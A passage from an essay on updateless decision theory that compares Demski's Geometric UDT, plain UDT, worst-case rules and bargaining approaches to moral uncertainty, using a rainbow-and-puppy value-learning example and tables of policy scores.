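Demski thinks another case makes the point better. An agent's prior gives equal weight to Earth and to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is updateful. On Earth, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, the agent refuses to pay Omega even when it is certain that it is on Earth. If the prior gave Lizard World a weight of only 1%, the reward would have to exceed 0.99 × 4,950 / 0.01 = $490,050, but the reward is hypothetical and can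 be set that high.

The same worry arises with No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. Demski adds that the worry comes from what an agent needs in order to learn. An agent must start with a broad prior, because it can't learn about possibilities it has ruled out, but a broad prior is likely to contain lizards. When philosophers say that UDT pays Omega, they assume that the agent already has a suitable prior for the problem, and they don't explain how it could have learned that it faces this problem.

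A commenter replied that updating agents have a similar problem. Someone might give a high prior to a God who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski answered that an updating agent can lower the weight of a strange hypothesis as evidence comes in, whereas a UDT agent always judges policies by the original weight. This difference matters for hypotheses that predict what the agent will see, but it does not help much with the God in the example, who leaves no evidence.

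Another commenter thought that lizards who punish updating might balance those who reward it. Demski admitted that he had overstated how often such worlds would interfere, but he doubted that everything would cancel out.

### Learning which prior is correct

Demski asks the essay's imaginary critic whether an agent that has to estimate people's prior should be updateless about what that prior is. The critic says it should not, and that the agent should find out which prior is correct and then use it. He imagines that people have narrowed their own prior to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and can't tell which is correct, but the agent they are building will be able to. If P₁ is correct and the agent uses a 50–50 mixture, the result will be a catastrophe by P₁'s standard. Demski replies that the critic has just invented Demski's new decision theory for him, and that people are in the same position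 as the agent because they too are still working out which prior to use.

Demski wants a standard of "correct" by which 50–50 is the right prior for a fair coin, even though the coin will land only one way, but he doesn't claim to have found one. The standard can't just be accuracy, because a perfectly accurate prior would give probability 1 to tails if the coin is going to land tails, and an agent that used it would never pay Omega.

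For known and fully nosy hypotheses, the proposal works if "which good is valuable?" counts as a question about the correct prior. An agent in the puppy world then gives the rainbow hypothesis zero weight and makes puppies. It remains updateless about coin tosses, so it still pays Omega. As with exclusion, the agent forgoes the swap that would have been better under both hypotheses. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski presents as a formal version of open-mindedness, recovers the swap by using the updateful policy only as a fallback.

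*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* also offers a condition called Eventual Learning, which doesn't require sorting questions into kinds. Pₙ is the prior after conditioning on everything the agent has observed up to time n. At time t, the agent chooses by UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. The agent can be updateless about recent observations, but it eventually updates on each of them.

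Suppose the lag is ten weeks. An agent that sees the coin land tails pays Omega for ten weeks and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every time, because its prior never includes the latest toss. With fully nosy hypotheses, an agent in the puppy world makes rainbows for ten weeks and puppies from then on. It learns, but only because it stops being updateless about its values. An Omega that waited more than ten weeks to collect would get nothing. Demski offers the condition mainly to show what UDT lacks and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

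A stricter condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. If both hypotheses are fully nosy, no agent in the puppy world could meet this condition, because the original prior always favors rainbows there while the updated prior always favors puppies. Requiring Learning-UDT is therefore another form of exclusion, since the condition can hold only if the prior contains no such conflict.

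The imaginary critic objects that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved UDT stable, though he and colleagues have since sketched proofs that rely on further assumptions. His other answer, which doesn't depend on those proofs, is that a broad prior gives an agent reasons to deviate from what looks best in its own world, but those reasons may not be good ones if the prior is bad.

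### Soto's argument

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that being updateless is not enough for very capable agents to avoid destructive conflicts. Every agent has to decide how much its later actions should depend on what it learns. Greater dependence lets the agent respond better to its situation but also makes the agent easier to exploit. An updateless agent makes this decision using its prior, and there is no rule for making it that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

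Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, since they respond to it just as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* he also accepts that an agent that only wants to maximize expected value by a given prior should be updateless. He worries that the prior may be bad and the agent may be stuck with it. Two agents with different priors may also commit to incompatible policies, for example because they disagree about what division is fair, and both may lose as a result.

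Soto therefore also doubted Demski's remedy. In a comment on the 2024 essay, he argued that no general method distinguishes safe updates from unsafe ones, because someone could punish an agent for updating on which prior is correct just as easily as for updating on a coin flip. Demski suggested paying Omega only some of the time, to get part of the benefit of being updateless without giving up too much in any one world. Soto replied that this divides the decisions between the two approaches, but that no single decision gets the advantages of both. He would rather study which updates are safe for people in their actual environment than look for a general rule.

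The agent in Demski's example also depends on its prior to decide whether to respond to what it learns, though nobody is exploiting it. If the rainbow hypothesis has weight p, always making rainbows is worth 200p, always making puppies is worth 180(1 − p), and learning is worth 100p + 90(1 − p). The value of learning is the average of the other two, so it can tie with them but never beat both. Revising the weights on these hypotheses, by reflection or otherwise, therefore can't give the agent a positive reason to learn while the revised prior still covers both worlds.

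## Where the views part: expected value, guarantees and a common scale

If the two fully nosy hypotheses are the only ones considered, no prior makes the learning policy strictly best, so anyone who objects to making rainbows everywhere has to object to something other than the prior. Demski objects to judging policies by their average value under the prior. One could also object to the figures being averaged, 100 and 90, because they compare what is good under one hypothesis with what is good under another, and it isn't obvious that such comparisons mean anything.

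### Two readings of a 50–50 weighting

In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski suggested that he and cousin_it were picturing different agents. As he saw it, cousin_it's agent has no preferences beyond the probabilities and utilities it can currently state. Demski was picturing people whose true preferences may differ from anything they understand well enough to build into a machine, so he accepts the all-rainbow policy only if the 50–50 weighting is a preference. If the weighting is a credence, he regards bargaining as a good approximation to maximizing the true values, provided the agent is good at learning values.

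cousin_it answered that full nosiness turns the second reading back into the first. Scoring the policies under both readings shows how far he is right. Under the first, people have mixed preferences, so in either world they give half weight to rainbows and half to puppies, wherever the agent makes them. Under the second, they care about one good only, and which one it is depends on the world.

| Policy | Mixed preferences (rainbow world / puppy world) | Uncertain values (rainbow world / puppy world) | Average under either reading |
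|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 / 100 | 200 / 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 90 / 90 | 0 / 180 | 90 |
| Learning policy | 95 / 95 | 100 / 90 | 95 |
| Make the wrong good in each world | 95 / 95 | 100 / 90 | 95 |

The averages are the same under both readings, so an agent that ranks policies by their average must rank them the same way under both. If people cared only about their own world, always making rainbows would still be worth 50 under both readings, but learning would be worth 95 with uncertain values and only 47.5 with mixed preferences.

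Demski came close to granting this in his early draft. He saw that the case for learning assumes values that are not nosy. People with nosy values, he wrote, want the good they actually value in every world, rather than wanting their values satisfied "whatever they are." He began to say that the assumption could be justified another way, but the draft breaks off there.

Always making rainbows has the same average value on both views, but it is worth 100 in both worlds to people with mixed preferences and either 200 or nothing to people with uncertain values. Demski's finished reply depends on this difference.

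### Whether bargaining is better by the true values

In that reply, Demski says cousin_it insists on maximizing an explicit estimate of value even when another option is provably better by one's true values. He compares his approach to that of frequentist statisticians, who assume that a quantity has a true but unknown value and look for methods with guarantees about it. An unbiased estimator, for example, gives the right answer on average whatever the true value is. He argues that people who don't know their true values can still know that Geometric UDT is better by those values.

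This is correct if the alternative is an updateful agent, but not if it is plain UDT. In the original example, Geometric UDT keeps to the learning policy, so if people turn out to value rainbows, it gives them 100, where plain UDT would have given them 200.

| | Puppy hypothesis | Rainbow hypothesis | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: updateful agent | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Original example: Geometric UDT | 90 | 100 | 95 |
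| Original example: plain UDT | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Case with gains: updateful agent | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Case with gains: Geometric UDT | 90 | 150 | 120 |
| Case with gains: plain UDT | 0 | 250 | 125 |

Demski describes a conflict between maximizing an estimate and taking an action known to be better. No choice of payoffs can produce this conflict if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, as Demski assumes. A policy that scored higher than plain UDT's choice under every hypothesis would also have a higher average, whatever the weights, so plain UDT would have chosen it instead.

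His claim that bargaining approximates the best option also depends on how nosy the hypotheses are. When each hypothesis counts only its own world, the learning policy gives people the maximum, 90 or 100. When the hypotheses are fully nosy, the maximum rises to 180 or 200, and learning gives people half of it. The swap in the case with gains gives them 60% of the maximum under each hypothesis.

Bargaining guarantees a minimum score. In both the original example and the case with gains, the lower of the two scores is 90 instead of 0, but the average value is 5 units lower.

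### Maximizing the worst case

If a floor is the aim, the agent could go straight for the policy with the highest one. Demski mentions a justification along these lines, though he says it isn't the argument he has been making. It appeals to Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that a person can't express in definite probabilities. (He also wonders whether Geometric Rationality could supply a justification of its own.)

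The version he has in mind is infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which Kosoy explains in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest, as if an opponent were picking the distribution. Filan asks what would be lost by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy answers that averaging produces a single prior, which gives guarantees only about environments that match something in it. The guarantees of the worst-case rule require only that the true environment lie somewhere in the set.

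Suppose the set contains every possible weighting of the two fully nosy hypotheses. The worst case for a policy is then the lower of its two scores, which is 0 for always making either good and 90 for learning. The agent can do better by spending 9/19 of the two worlds' combined resources on rainbows and 10/19 on puppies, because

200 × 9/19 = 180 × 10/19 ≈ 94.7.

The agent could achieve this by following the learning policy but diverting 1/19 of the rainbow world's resources to puppies. It could also use the same 9-to-10 split in both worlds without finding out which one is actual. Even the learning policy's scores of 90 and 100 don't require observation, since the agent can match them by splitting each world's resources equally between the two goods. A floor therefore protects the puppy hypothesis but gives the agent no reason to observe anything. The agent has a reason to observe only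 if the hypotheses give somewhat less weight to the other world. When k is 0.9, learning still scores 90 and 100, while the equal split scores 85.5 and 95.

The worst-case rule can pick the 9-to-10 split even when the agent knows something about the weights. Suppose the builder says only that the puppy hypothesis has a weight between 0.45 and 0.55. Always making rainbows is then worth at least 200 × 0.45 = 90, learning is worth at least 94.5, and the split is worth 94.7 at any weight, so the rule picks the split. If the builder narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.5, always making rainbows is worth at least 100 and the rule agrees with cousin_it. The choice depends on whether the range includes 10/19, the weight at which plain UDT would switch from rainbows to puppies.

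*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) mentions a view of ordinary uncertainty that fits this pattern. On that view, someone with determinate credences should maximize expected value, and someone with no clue what credences to have should use the worst-case rule. Part of the dispute between Demski and cousin_it would then be about whether "50–50" expresses a definite judgment or the lack of one.

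### What would settle the first dispute

The argument would end, without settling any question of principle, if people's nosiness turned out to be below 0.9, because maximizing the average would then favor learning too. It would also end if people turned out to have no definite odds, since there would then be a case for using the worst-case rule. The disagreement remains for people with fully nosy values and exact odds of one half, who must decide whether to give up 5 units of average value to raise the lower score from 0 to 90.

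Many people would think that a good bargain, and an ordinary expected utility maximizer can agree. If its utility has diminishing returns across worlds, the learning policy can have higher expected utility than always making rainbows. But then the agent is cautious because of what it values, and cousin_it can accept that without conceding anything.

Under Demski's rule, no value hypothesis may fall below its fallback, however much the others would gain. The rule does not protect heads and tails worlds in this way, because an agent that protected the tails worlds would refuse to pay Omega. MacAskill and colleagues, by contrast, are open to rules for moral uncertainty that give extra weight to bad outcomes, but only if the same rules are right for ordinary factual uncertainty. To settle the dispute in his favor, Demski would have to explain why uncertainty about what is valuable calls for a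 guarantee when uncertainty about how a coin landed does not. His 2024 suggestion that the agent should be updateless about coins but not about which prior is correct makes the distinction he needs, but he has not found a standard of correctness that would justify it.

### Doubling the value of puppies

So far, both sides have assumed payoffs of 100 and 90. Suppose someone doubles every score under the puppy hypothesis, so that each world full of puppies is worth 180. If each hypothesis counts only its own worlds, the agent still learns, because it never has to weigh puppies against rainbows. If the hypotheses are fully nosy, always making puppies is now worth 180, learning 140 and always making rainbows 100. Plain UDT then switches from making only rainbows to making only puppies, as it would with any multiplier above 10/9.

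Under the puppy hypothesis alone, the doubling doesn't change the ranking of policies or of gambles between them. We therefore can't tell from puppy-lovers' choices whether 90 or 180 is the right figure. Demski gives puppies the lower score because they are harder to produce. This makes sense if a puppy matters as much to a puppy-lover as a rainbow does to a rainbow-lover, but neither hypothesis implies that it does.

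In the case with gains, plain UDT gives three different answers as the multiplier grows, and Geometric UDT gives only one.

| Multiplier on puppy scores | Always rainbows | Swap the locations | Always puppies | Plain UDT chooses | Geometric UDT chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 120 | 75 | Always rainbows | The swap |
| 2 | 125 | 165 | 150 | The swap | The swap |
| 4 | 125 | 255 | 300 | Always puppies | The swap |

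The worst-case rule also depends on the scale, but in the opposite direction. In the original example, doubling the puppy scores makes the puppy hypothesis look better off, so the agent raises the share of rainbows from 9/19 to 9/14. For the same reason, adding 1,000 to every puppy score leads the agent to make only rainbows, although this addition affects neither plain UDT nor Nash's solution. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish comparing units between theories from comparing levels, and the worst-case rule needs comparable levels, while plain UDT needs only comparable units.

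For plain UDT, doubling the puppy scores has the same effect as raising the puppy hypothesis's weight from 1/2 to 2/3. Under the weighted form of Geometric UDT, scale and weight have different effects. In the case with gains, raising the rainbow hypothesis's weight to 0.8 changes the deal, but quadrupling its utilities does not. An observer could therefore learn something about the agent's weights separately from its utility scales, which is impossible with plain UDT.

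### Expected choiceworthiness

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they ask how people should act if they are unsure which moral theory is true. The most widely discussed answer is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average over theories, weighted by the person's credence in each. Plain UDT maximizes the same kind of average in every world when all its hypotheses are fully nosy. But the updateless agent always uses its original credences, whereas a person's can change.

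MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that we should treat moral and factual uncertainty the same way. They reply to the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7. They also argue that stakes matter. If an act is slightly better than its alternative on a theory with 51% credence but gravely wrong on a theory with 49% credence, choosing it seems reckless.

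MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) recommends the rule on the condition that every theory specifies how large the differences between options are, and that those differences are comparable across theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows how hard it can be to compare them. For example, someone might be able to save five people by killing one, and divide her credence equally between utilitarianism and a theory that forbids killing the innocent. To apply the rule, she must know whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than one killing is according to the other theory, and neither theory includes that comparison.

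The encyclopedia describes three ways to find a common scale. One is to use something the theories agree about. If a person is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does too, a unit of welfare can measure value under both views. The rainbow and puppy hypotheses have no value in common, but suppose both also valued songs. If a rainbow were worth one song under the rainbow hypothesis and a puppy were worth two under the puppy hypothesis, the scores would be 100 and 180, and plain UDT would make puppies. This method is convincing where it applies, but many pairs of theories have too little in common to use it.

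Another proposal holds that every moral theory places options on one universal scale. Critics ask what evidence could bear on a theory's position on that scale. Under this proposal, the original puppy hypothesis and its doubled version would count as rivals, even though they imply the same choice in every case.

The third method adjusts the scales so that each theory has equal influence. Ted Lockhart's version makes the distance between the best and worst available options the same for every theory. In the original example, it divides the puppy scores by 180 and the rainbow scores by 200, which gives all four policies an average of 0.5. The agent then has no reason to prefer rainbows, but it has no reason to learn either. In the case with gains, the method divides by 150 and 250 instead. The swap then scores 0.6 under both hypotheses, while always making puppies or always making rainbows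 averages 0.5 and learning averages 0.4. An agent that maximized this adjusted average would make the same swap as Geometric UDT, without bargaining.

A known fault of Lockhart's method is that it can lead to a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory, because it sets the scales afresh for each decision. An agent using UDT1.1 avoids this by choosing its policy once. A later proposal instead equalizes the variance over all possible options, but this requires weighting infinitely many options, and there may be no principled way to do that.

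### Moral theories at the bargaining table

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, ask whether treating moral theories as bargainers could avoid the need to compare their units. Like Demski, they use a weighted form of Nash's solution, with each theory weighted by the person's credence in it.

They find it unclear what the fallback should be. Bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Their candidates include the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and doing what a randomly drawn theory prefers, where each theory's chance of being drawn equals the credence in it.

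One of their main results is that when two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and the fallback is the worst result for each theory, Nash's solution gives both theories the same scores as the random draw. This applies to the original rainbow and puppy example because all its policies lie on the line between always making rainbows and always making puppies. The draw gives the puppy hypothesis half of 180 and the rainbow hypothesis half of 200, as does the learning policy.

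But the match depends on the even odds. If the rainbow hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.9, the scores become 18 and 180, so the agent makes few puppies even with conclusive evidence for them. With Demski's fallback, the scores stay at 90 and 100. The agent responds to evidence because Demski starts the bargaining from the updateful policy, not because the bargaining maximizes a product.

Other bargaining proposals also leave open whether to use original or updated credences. In Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, representatives of the theories start with shares of a person's resources in proportion to her credences, then negotiate. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like a proportional split. Shares based on the original credences of Demski's agent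 would again produce scores of 18 and 180, while shares based on its updated credences would produce the learning policy.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that bargaining favors compromises. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories. If bargaining starts from each theory's worst result, Nash's solution picks the middle option whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Expected choiceworthiness makes the same choices on this scale. But if the first theory's scores are tripled, expected choiceworthiness at even odds switches to that theory's favorite, by 1.5 to 1.4, while Nash's solution still picks the middle option.

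### What bargaining gets wrong

Bargaining avoids comparing units, but its result can still depend on things that look irrelevant. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is unsure whether animals count morally. Cash for poor communities scores 10 either way. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 if animals count and 0 if they don't, and eradicating a disease that also harms some animals scores 15 and 9. A fourth applicant then proposes pointless experiments on rats, which score −50 and 0.

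Nobody would fund the fourth proposal, but including it can change which of the others wins. At even odds, with a fallback of the worst available result for each theory, the product of gains is highest for eradication when there are three proposals and for cash when there are four. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness with Lockhart's adjustment produces the same reversal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would fix both methods by ignoring any option that is worse than some other option according to at least one theory and better according to none, and they judge the two methods roughly equal on this point.

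Bargaining alone has a fault that appears when a person has two decisions to make. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her credence between a utilitarian theory, on which the decision about money matters more, and common-sense morality, which gives more weight to the decision about killing.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
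|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10 utilitarian, −10 common sense | 9 utilitarian, 9 common sense |
| Help homeless people | −9 utilitarian, −9 common sense | −10 utilitarian, 10 common sense |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, a coin toss settles each one, and both theories average 0. If they bargain over the pair, Jenny lets two die and prevents extinction, and both theories get 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem because nobody can bargain over all of life's decisions at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads to the same choices either way if the issues are independent.

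Geometric UDT has the same weakness in principle. In the case with gains, an agent that bargained separately in each world would never find the swap, because any change within one world harms one of the hypotheses. Geometric UDT finds the swap by bargaining over whole policies, so the agent must be able to consider every situation at once.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to the kind of caution that bargaining involves. James wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure which matters more. The split can be optimal under Nash's solution, but a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause is then just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to toss for it. Demski's floor has the same problem because it applies to expected utility. A fair coin toss between making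 puppies everywhere and making rainbows everywhere also scores 90 and 100, but half the time it leaves puppy-lovers with no puppies in any world.

Bargaining does better when an improbable hypothesis assigns enormous value to an outcome. Suppose the puppy hypothesis has a prior weight of only 0.001 but scores a world of puppies at 1,000,000. For plain UDT with fully nosy hypotheses, making puppies then contributes 1,000 to expected value in each world, while making rainbows contributes 99.9. The agent therefore makes puppies even after conclusive evidence that only rainbows are valuable. An updateful agent would drop the puppy hypothesis on seeing that evidence, and Geometric UDT would still make rainbows in the rainbow world. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash's solution is somewhat more resistant than expected choiceworthiness to domination by improbable, high-stakes theories. However,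 the less probable theory can still determine the decision if the fallback is very bad for the more probable one.

The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The abstract of the published version (2024) calls it an open question which is better.

### What would settle the second dispute

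The answer depends on whether a puppy-lover's puppy can matter more or less than a rainbow-lover's rainbow. If it can, a bargaining agent ignores the difference, sometimes with bad results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine and 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Refraining seems the obvious choice. But if these are her only two options and the fallback is the worst result for each view, then under Nash's solution she eats meat with a probability of 60%.

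If nothing sets a common scale, the case for making rainbows everywhere fails, because it depends on a difference between 100 and 90 that a change of units could reverse. cousin_it could still say that the agent has no reason to find out which world it is in, but not which good it should make.

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests where a common scale might come from. A person should ask how much she desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Her answers for different theories are then all about her own desires, which makes them easier to compare. This suits Demski's framework, where the agent has a single utility function that applies one standard or the other depending on a fact about the world. The builder has to put both standards on one scale to write that function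 down, and she could do it by asking how much she would want puppies if she turned out to be someone who values them. Her answer might be vague, but it would only need to show whether the multiplier is above or below 10/9.
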